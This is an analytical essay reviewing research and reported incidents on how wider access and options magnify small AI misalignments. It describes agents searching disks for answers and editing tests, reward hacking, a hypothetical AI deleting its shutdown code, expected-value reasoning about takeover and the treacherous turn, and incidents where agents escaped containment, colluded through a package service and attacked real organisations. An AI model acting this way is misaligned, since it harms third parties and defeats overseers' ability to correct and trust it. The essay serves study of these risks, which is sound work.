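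*Coding or Cheating?* (Yuntao Gui, 2026) suggests that models would at least look for a way to cheat. Gui gave recent models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, three times each, and removed every known route to the official solution, including internet access and later versions in the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, which a count of successful cheating would have missed. Typically a model first made an honest attempt. When that stalled, it looked through the project's history for a later fix, then through the raw storage beneath the history, and then across the whole disk.

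Gui's classification may overcount in places. It puts listing the system's installed header files in the most severe category, but one of the tasks was to repair missing headers, and an honest engineer might list them too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids many of these judgement calls by planting a known exploit in each of 89 coding tasks, so that software can detect its use.

Gui argues that models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that accidentally contained them. This is plausible because many such environments come from real projects whose later history includes the fix. But the experiment didn't vary training, so it can't confirm this explanation.

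Outside coding, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) varied access to a single tool. Two older open models worked in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums. Asked to move $2,000, a model without the tool replied that the amount was over the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 never endorsed a forbidden transfer in text, but with the tool it broke the rules in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B broke the rules in none of the ordinary cases and 76% of the ambiguous ones.

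A model without the tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the experiment's design guarantees the rise from zero. The mismatch between what the models wrote and what they did is more informative. Llama would have had a perfect record on a text-only test. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how far either model's objective was from the designers' values, so the result is better evidence of the weakness of narrow tests than of the growth of a small error. The survey *How are AI agents used?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the underlying model, which determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, from the agent's tools, which determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action.

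### Longer tasks, harder tasks and stronger models

Longer tasks allow plans with more steps. Thaman joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step needing the results of the one before. Models took few shortcuts in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step was also the first where models couldn't check their own work, because the grader used hidden data. The jump may therefore be due more to this than to the length of the chain.

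*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the features. The instructions required the combinations to work, so a correct program would pass both sets. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the program, and for the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code. The gap stayed within 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 in tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line program that was meant to be a compiler but had only memorised the test inputs.

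Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together would also show a gap. Test coverage also fell as tasks got longer. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, while the long ones averaged 54 for about 46,000. The objective for a long task therefore left much more unchecked, so the original error was larger in the long tasks. This fits the neglect mechanism but makes it hard to tell how much harm length does by itself.

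More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of generating and improving candidate programs, including one that explores several branches and one that keeps whichever version has scored best so far. For OpenAI's Codex, keeping the best scorer produced the largest gap, as Goodhart's law would suggest. For another agent, OpenCode, keeping the best scorer did better than branching.

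The evidence is mixed on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman made tasks harder by adding data and tightening limits, so that an honest solution took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. Every model then took shortcuts more often, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rising from 0% to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Gui also found that attempts to find the answer clustered on the hardest tasks. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones.

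The experiments' designs may explain the difference. In Thaman's tasks, extra difficulty made honest work harder but left the known shortcuts in place. On an impossible task no honest work can pass, so difficulty mainly affects how hard it is to understand the code well enough to cheat. Behaviour seems to depend on how much effort a shortcut takes compared with honest work. If so, a system's behaviour can get worse without any new options, because its old ones stop working.

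More capable models are not consistently worse either. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, largely because those models built programs that worked. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and took no shortcuts.

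Training may matter more than general ability. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, trained mostly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, although its success rate was only slightly higher. All the training after the base model differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does suggest that comparisons between commercial models give conflicting results because those models differ in training as well as in strength. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the size of the network, but their agents were far simpler.

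### Whether systems pursue a wrong objective consistently

The argument also assumes that a system pursues U with some consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tests this by measuring *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scattered mistakes) rather than bias (the same mistake each time). The researchers gave models science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times.

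Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning often means the question is hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still less consistent in the longer attempts, though accuracy was about the same. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected. A system that behaves like this is unlikely to carry out a long plan for a hidden goal.

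The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, less consistent on the hardest. In the synthetic test where variance came to dominate, models imitated a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both kinds of error shrank as the models grew, but the models' grasp of where to go improved faster than their ability to keep going there reliably.

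The researchers suggest, without testing the idea, that a wider action space may itself make consistent optimisation harder, because a system with more possible behaviours has more ways to stray from what it is optimising for. If so, this would partly offset the danger the argument describes.

The researchers split bias into two parts. The first is the difference between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe their tasks had almost none of the second, since a correct answer to a science question is exactly what people want. Where the objective is wrong, they expect that part of the error to dominate as models improve, because the other parts shrink. The argument about small misalignments concerns this case. The results are therefore evidence against capable models developing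 stable wrong goals of their own, but much weaker evidence against capable models reliably exploiting a flawed objective.

The coding experiments show some of the consistency that the argument depends on. Gui found that different models used similar sequences of commands to look for the answer. When Claude models cheated on the contradictory tests from software projects, they mainly edited the tests. In both cases, models responded to a flawed measure in recurring ways, even if they had no long-term plan.

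Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistency. When o4-mini answered science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging often doesn't work for actions, because many of them, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and tried again.

Another way to look for consistent goals is to change a situation and see whether a system's behaviour changes as it would if the system had a particular goal. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the AI faced a threat or whether misbehaving would achieve anything.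 The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

The strategic and non-strategic features explained about the same amount of the variation, and the balance didn't shift as models became more capable. If models misbehaved mainly in pursuit of goals, the strategic features should have explained most of it. But the even split does not mean that the behaviour was random, because the non-strategic features include direct instructions, which ought to affect any system that follows orders. Misbehaviour was also rare, and Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw none until they adjusted their first versions of the scenarios to produce some. Their most consistent finding was that more capable models responded more strongly to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, though models varied a great deal.

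## When the new options include avoiding correction

When OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a folder of grading data, Thaman could remove the folder and run the task again. In most of the failures in the coding experiments, people likewise found the fault and could do something about it. But a system with enough possible actions also has ways to stop people from switching it off, retraining it or taking away its access. These options matter more than others because they determine how long an error lasts. If a faulty system costs a company $1,000 a day and the company replaces it after a month, the fault costs about $30,000. If the company can't replace it, the losses continue, and nobody can fix the system's later faults either.

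Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a capable AI system that seeks power with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but the AI system would also try to spread and plan around the people who want to contain it.

A system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. In an example from Arbital, programmers install code that suspends an AI when it has a certain kind of bad thought, so that they can edit its objective. The code works throughout development. Later, a smarter version of the AI realizes that running the code can only lower its score on its present objective, so it deletes the code.

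But a system won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Ten million dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them steal it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says that writers on AI risk are often vague about why usefulness would lead a system to seek power, and that he was too in earlier work.

### Carlsmith's five factors

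The question of whether a system would avoid correction arises only if the system chooses its actions by planning, sticks to its plan, and considers plans that involve gaining power. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, a system with five minutes to fetch coffee has no use for a plan to take over the world, which would take too long.

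Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and that companies are working towards the rest because a good automated employee would meet them. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that errors become less consistent over longer tasks, which is a reason to doubt that present models would stick to a long plan.

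A system that meets all the conditions may still have no good reason to seize power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), also by Carlsmith, sets out five factors that determine whether it does, and gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system.

- **Satisfaction** is how much she values her best alternative to stealing, which is to go on doing her job.
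- **Ambition** is how much she values what she would have if she succeeded. That is $10 million, but also a life in another country under a false name.
- **Inhibition** is how much she minds what she would have to do on the way, which includes lying and stealing.
- **Chance of success** is how likely she thinks she is to get away with it, say 50%.
- **Aversion to failure** is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, which might end in prison.

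The most extreme way for an AI to avoid correction is to take over the world, but the same factors apply to smaller acts, such as interfering with a single shutdown.

How ambitious someone is depends on what kind of success they could realistically achieve. A person might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no interest in ruling it after a nuclear war, even if they had no moral objection to starting one. Likewise, an AI system that needs help from other systems with different goals can expect only a share of what they win together.

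### The decision in numbers

Let every outcome have a score on the system's objective, U. Write c for the score from cooperating, s for the score from a successful takeover, r for the cost of the route by the system's own lights, f for the score after a failed attempt, and p for the chance of success. Takeover then has the higher expected score when

p × (s − r) + (1 − p) × f > c.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system would simply subtract its inhibitions like this, but the simplification makes the trade-offs easy to see.

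Suppose a system values cooperating at 0.99, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, and doesn't care how it gets its results. Attempting a takeover risks 0.99 to gain 0.01, so it is better on average only if the chance of success is above 99%. If the system's dislike of the method lowers the value of a successful takeover by 0.02, to 0.98, then cooperating is better even when success is certain.

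| Case | c | s | r | f | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly satisfied | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Minds the route a little | 0.99 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Minds the route more | 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | None is enough |
| Loses little by failing | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Half satisfied | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Hardly satisfied | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Half satisfied, shares the gains with nine others | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | None is enough |

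The fourth row shows that even a system that gets 99% of what it could possibly have will gamble at even odds if failure would leave it almost no worse off. Failure is more likely to be that harmless for small acts than for takeovers. If the worst result of resisting one retraining run is that the retraining goes ahead anyway, a slight preference for the present objective could make resistance worthwhile.

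Whether an AI gains by taking over can depend heavily on the risk of failure. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists, and make some spares. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this plan looks much less attractive if there is even a 1% chance that people will shut the AI down and destroy its one paperclip. If the AI was already 99.9% sure it had made the paperclip, takeover could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the risk of losing the paperclip would lower it by about ten times as much.

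### What more options do to the sum

A wider action space raises p even if U doesn't change, because better planning, more permissions and less supervision all make an attempt more likely to succeed. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes this from two other ways capability adds to the danger. One is that people will use more capable systems more widely and check their work less, which also widens the action space. The other is that more capable systems may be more likely to develop seriously wrong goals, which would change U.

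The essay also gives one researcher's rough, very uncertain estimates of how quickly the combined risk might rise if developers made no special effort against it. The risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, a 5% chance for systems that make it ten times as fast, and a 25% chance for systems just capable of doing the research without people.

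More options also lower r, because the system can pick the route it penalizes least. Suppose the nearly satisfied system from the table is practically certain to succeed by any route. It gains only if the penalty it assigns to some route is below 0.01. If each penalty is a random number between 0 and 1, a single route has a 1% chance of falling below that threshold. The chance that at least one route does is 63% with 100 routes and 99% with 500. This kind of selection finds gaps in the system's inhibitions, just as it finds errors in a reward model.

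The calculation assumes that the system's objections to different routes are independent, which may be badly wrong. If every route requires deceiving people and the system strongly objects to all deception, then 500 routes are no better for it than one. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related point that when a system has only a few routes open to it, even fairly imprecise training against deception and harm might be enough to rule them all out.

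Widening the system's options can also raise c, because the same system will find better ways to get what it wants with people's permission. If those improve faster than its chances of a successful takeover, it becomes safer. So the effect on the sum depends on which options are added.

When takeover becomes very easy by very many routes, failure is so unlikely that the system can ignore it, and the system can probably find a route that it doesn't mind. The choice then depends only on whether s is greater than c, which it is even if s is 1 and c is 0.99. Carlsmith argues that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover depends heavily on assuming this situation. In it, a system that is almost satisfied still has an incentive to take over, though a weaker one than a system that is hardly satisfied. Even a system with excellent values might take over to do a little more good, unless it objected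 to taking power as such.

Carlsmith concludes that predicting takeover when it is very easy doesn't require value fragility, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different futures under strong optimisation. The claim matters when takeover is hard, because whether the system tries then depends on the size of c. If the claim is true of U and V, a future that people run according to V may be almost worthless by U. The system would then be barely satisfied with that future, and in the table a 5% chance of success would be enough for it to attempt takeover. If the claim is false of U and V, the system may get nearly everything it wants from a future that people control.

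This concerns how people's plans score on U, whereas the discussion of small misalignments usually concerns how the system's plans score on V. Knowing that U and V differ only slightly isn't enough to answer either question. A system may also have several aims, some of which could keep c high whatever happens in the long run. For example, it might care about following today's instructions or finishing its current task, and a takeover attempt would interfere with both.

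Takeover may never be that easy for any system. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system could have such an advantage if capabilities rise very fast. But many slightly weaker systems would already exist by then, some of them working on security and monitoring. He expects a broader condition to be much harder to avoid, in which people stay in control only because they successfully limit what their AI systems can do or because those systems choose not to seize power. In that condition, a failure has a real chance of being irreversible.

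### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls it a *treacherous turn* when a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The word "turn" can mislead, because the system's behaviour changes but its values do not. The half-satisfied system from the table cooperates when its chance of success is 10% or 40%, and tries to take over at 60%. Someone who watched it at 10% and 40% would have seen no decline in cooperation.

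Arbital distinguishes a treacherous turn from "more possibilities, more problems" by changing one sign in the formula from the first section. The expected V of the AI's early policy, E[V | π₁], is still positive by the programmers' beliefs but is now negative by the AI's own. The AI already knows that this policy will end badly as judged by V. Its behaviour may still be good by V until its options widen, and the AI may expect this too, but what it plans to do afterwards is bad by V.

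If the AI in the smile example thinks of giving people heroin and does so at once, the programmers see that something is wrong and change its objective. But if it understands people well enough to predict that response, the policy that produces the most smiles in the long run is to behave exactly as the programmers hope until they can no longer intervene.

Bostrom uses the term more broadly than Arbital does, also applying it to the AI that sincerely pleases its sponsor until it thinks of the electrodes. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the excerpt from his book that describes the idea, he adds that a deceptive system needn't be trying to survive. It might let people shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with a similar objective.

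### Danaher's objection

If a dangerous system would pass the same tests as a safe one, tests may seem worthless. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher thinks that Bostrom's argument comes close to implying this, and that such an implication would be a very serious drawback.

Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a reply in a debate about God. Critics of religion argue that much suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good God wouldn't allow it. *Sceptical theists* reply that people can't judge this, because God might have reasons beyond human understanding. According to Danaher, Bostrom similarly argues that people can't conclude an AI is friendly even if it seems friendly in every test, because it might have long-term plans that they can't see.

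Danaher sees two opposite consequences. One is that the argument defeats itself. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then a dangerous one may already exist. When he wrote, it could have been Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. Danaher suggests this is absurd, and compares it to David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may have been right, but people sensibly ignore his argument in daily life.

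The other consequence is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If no test can show that an AI is safe, perhaps people should stop all AI research now. Danaher doesn't choose between the two consequences, but he notes one reason to take the second more seriously. Believers think God made the whole world, so they can treat everything in it as some evidence of God's intentions, whereas people would see an AI only in the artificial setting of a test.

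Yudkowsky's reply, quoted on Arbital, accepts part of the objection. Suppose you will make a deal on Wednesday in which an honest partner would give you a billion dollars and a con man would steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you repeatedly ask your partner for a five-dollar bill, and he gives you one every time. This is almost no evidence that he is honest, because a con man would hand over the bills too. For an AI system, the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of its thoughts that starts before it could have learned to hide them.

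The reply doesn't lead to general scepticism, because it relies on a specific and obvious motive. It is much easier to explain why a con man would have a warm handshake than why a good God would create malaria.

Danaher's objection holds only if a deceptive system almost never gives itself away in tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. If a deceptive system passes every test, the chance is still 10% after a thousand clean tests. If it instead gives itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time, the chance that the system is deceptive falls to about 4% after 100 clean tests and below 0.1% after 500.

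This also answers the point about Watson, because a treacherous turn requires a system that makes long-term plans and understands what its testers want to see, and there was no reason to think Watson could do either. Good behaviour by such a system is ordinary evidence of how it will behave, though only in situations like those in the tests. That evidence gets weaker as systems become better at predicting their testers, which is also when knowing how they will behave matters most. An average rate of slips across many systems would be weak evidence about the most capable one.

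Tests can also provide evidence about incentives. If a system believes it has a real 40% chance of gaining power and turns it down, it would probably need a higher chance before it tried. But this doesn't show what the system would do at 90%, and the result shows nothing if the system suspected a test.

### Keeping a slightly misaligned system cooperative

Developers can try to change any of the terms in the sum. Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what a system wants and shaping what it can do, and thinks people have paid too much attention to the extremes of each. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed and by teaching children that it is wrong, rather than by making it impossible or raising perfect citizens. Developers could similarly combine the two approaches, at least for systems that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful.

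An aversion to taking power would be especially useful. A system that is averse to having power nobody gave it places less value on a successful takeover by any route, whereas an aversion only to lying discourages just the routes that involve lying. For the nearly satisfied system, a drop of 0.02 in the value of success is enough to deter a takeover, even if success is certain. More options don't weaken this protection as long as the aversion applies to all of them.

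That condition is hard to meet, because the system's idea of "taking power" could be slightly wrong, and a wide search might find a kind of takeover that doesn't fit that idea. The aversion also can't be too broad, because a system that runs a company has to acquire money and make decisions that affect other people. It should object only to gaining power in ways that its designers don't intend. Corrigibility, the aim of designing a system to accept correction, is related but more ambitious.

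The other approach is to let the system achieve most of its goals legitimately. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argues that even an AI with very different values could do better by selling its labour and spending the money on its goals than by trying to take over, because war is expensive and risky, and other AI systems would join people in resisting. He adds that the rest of the world is vastly more powerful than he is and hasn't violently disempowered him, even though he doesn't fully share almost anyone else's values.

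One reply is that the drawbacks Barnett describes would make takeover hard, whereas the classic argument rests on the premise that it is easy. Barnett answers that even an easy takeover can be a bad choice if peaceful trade offers nearly as much. In the sum, c may rise along with p. Another reply is that people may not be safe even if an AI obeys the law. It might legally persuade politicians to permit something disastrous, or people might choose to hand over control and regret it later.

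*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out what it would cost to pay a misaligned system to cooperate. Suppose its score rises in direct proportion to its resources, and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. But suppose that developers have trained it so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and w dollars are worth

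1 − e^(−0.01w).

Such a system values $500 almost as much as the universe. If it has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

In general, if q is the chance that people pay and p is the chance that a takeover succeeds, the payment must be more than

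100 × ln(q / (q − p)) dollars.

At q = 90% and p = 50%, this is about $81. The required payment rises without limit as p approaches q, and once p reaches q, no payment is enough. The system's trust in people therefore matters as much as the amount they offer. Making the system even more cautious can also backfire, because an extremely cautious system might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

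Nobody has yet shown that training can reliably produce preferences like these in very capable systems. The case for trying is that a wide range of preferences would work. Even a system 10,000 times less cautious would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be less than its work is worth.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the same reasoning to unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score on each task. It compares them to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat. Suppose developers promise a system with such wants 99% of what it wants for as long as they don't catch it undermining them. Takeover then becomes attractive to the system only when the chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability it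 assigns to developers keeping their promise. If that probability is 80%, the threshold is about 79%.

This fails if the system doubts the promise or is very sure of success. It also fails, and can make matters worse, if the system has other preferences that are hard to satisfy. For example, a system that cares mostly about its scores and slightly about gaining power might start pursuing power once its scores are guaranteed. Developers also need to know what the system wants. In the essay's test of the method on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences, and it is unclear how far to believe it.

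None of these arrangements would restrain a system that had no objection to taking power and was nearly certain to succeed. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making deals before a system reaches that point, either with earlier systems or with the same system earlier in its training. These systems would have reason to doubt their chances, since an apparent opportunity to take power might be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal any misalignment or to help align later, more powerful systems.

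## When each mistake can do more harm

A system can become more dangerous without resisting correction or searching hard for high scores. It only has to act more often, or in places where its mistakes cost more. Call it a lapse when a system does something its designers would object to, whether because of a wrong objective or plain carelessness. As a first approximation,

expected harm = number of actions × lapses per action × average harm per lapse.

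Suppose a company replaces its assistant with one that lapses a tenth as often. Because the new assistant is so reliable, the company gives it twenty times as much work, including higher-stakes jobs, so the average lapse does ten times as much damage.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Lapse rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lapses per day | 1 | 2 |
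| Average harm per lapse | $10 | $100 |
| Expected harm per day | $10 | $200 |

Expected harm rises twentyfold, although anyone who tested both assistants on the same task would prefer the new one. The company would need a lapse rate of 1 in 200,000 to bring expected harm back to $10 a day.

The new assistant may still be a good bargain. Expected harm is one cent per action in both columns, so a company that earns more than a cent from each action does better with more actions. The bargain is worse for outsiders who bear the harm without sharing the profit. The size of each loss also matters. A company can budget for losing $200 a day. Losing $7.3 million once a century has the same average, but that loss could come in the first week and bankrupt the company.

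In practice the three terms are linked. According to Redwood Research, people keep AI systems out of high-stakes work mostly because the systems aren't yet capable enough to be worth using there. A falling lapse rate is therefore one reason people widen a system's reach.

The formula also uses an average, which can mislead if lapses are more common in some kinds of work than others. Suppose 1% of the new assistant's actions could each do $9,000 of damage and the rest only $10, for an average of about $100. If lapses are equally likely in all actions, two a day cost about $200. If they are a tenth as likely in the dangerous actions as in the rest, two a day cost about $38, and if they are ten times as likely, about $1,670. A test that only counts lapses would give the same result in all three cases.

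### Better aligned and more dangerous

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". It added that the model was much more capable than any before it, that people gave it more autonomy, and that its skills made it better at working around restrictions.

In the model's system card, a document of test results, Anthropic also named it the Claude model with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the comparison Anthropic used to explain this: a careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide can take them on harder climbs.

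*Overview*, a wiki about the system card, lists some of the measurements behind the first half of the claim. The rate of destructive actions in tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, went from succeeding about 20% of the time to almost never succeeding.

The lapse rate fell from 25% to 0.8%, a factor of about 31. By the formula, harm from destructive actions would still grow if the number of actions multiplied by the harm per lapse rose by more than that factor. But these measures cover only the lapse rate, so the claim that overall risk went up depends on Anthropic's judgement about the number of actions and the harm per lapse.

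A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation on a shared server and specifically warned it to be careful. It shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's. If it had only had permission to stop that researcher's jobs, the same carelessness would not have affected the other users.

Alignment doesn't improve with every release, either. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and noted that the newer model still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. But it had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection.

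### Claude models on the open internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them that July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it could reach the real internet. It also wasn't told which systems were in bounds. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public products.

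| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Mostly described the real internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real | Tested the internet and concluded that it was a replica |
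| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after accidentally making its own task impossible | Assumed that the system was part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had first tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times.

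Anthropic found two tendencies in these cases. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when that could cause harm.

Milder forms had appeared before, where they did little or no damage. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. During its training, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. In about one training episode in 4,000, it excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. That was true in training, so nobody was harmed, but the same excuse later accompanied an attack on real companies over the internet.

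This is the best evidence in the four cases that wider access magnified an existing tendency. The link is uncertain because Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, and it is unclear how closely the mild forms in training are related to the severe one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a larger incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or each other, but they shared a service for downloading software packages.

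About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in that service. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for not using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so they could have scored full marks by submitting the flags.

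Many of the tasks had no honest solution. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join in when they were allowed more reasoning.

Only a small percentage of the agents that OpenAI had started took part in the attack, but taking part was very common among those that came across the opportunity. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

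The incident also shows a weakness in the formula, which adds up lapses as if each happened separately. Here one agent's request for help drew in more than 50 others within hours. If each agent that lapses draws in 0.9 others on average, one initial lapse leads to an average of ten in total. If each draws in more than one, lapses can keep spreading until few agents are left to recruit. Some agents refused to join, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical".

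Earlier forms of the behaviour looked much less serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most of the reward hacks it sees as simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites. The first known message in the package service, in May, was a note asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Agents gained wider access, but their tendency to misbehave also grew stronger. Over a training run that contributed to the main model, they increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds and shared data they shouldn't have, because training had sometimes rewarded this.

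Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and couldn't query the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details.

### Faulty containment, honest error or serious misalignment

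Some people see these incidents mainly as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. Anthropic also called its incidents a "failure of operational security", as TechSpot reports, and believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

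Better containment would have prevented most of the damage. This is consistent with the idea that access magnifies small faults, because containment limits what a lapse can affect. Poor containment explains the OpenAI case less fully, since the agents defeated the containment by finding unknown flaws in the software. It also does not explain another incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

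The Claude models may have misunderstood where they were. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, when it described its first three cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. Much of their training does take place in simulations. A system with good values could still do great harm if it mistook a real company for part of a simulation.

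Anthropic's later experiments are evidence that Mythos 5, at least, did not make an innocent mistake. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged this possibility in 88% of those replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

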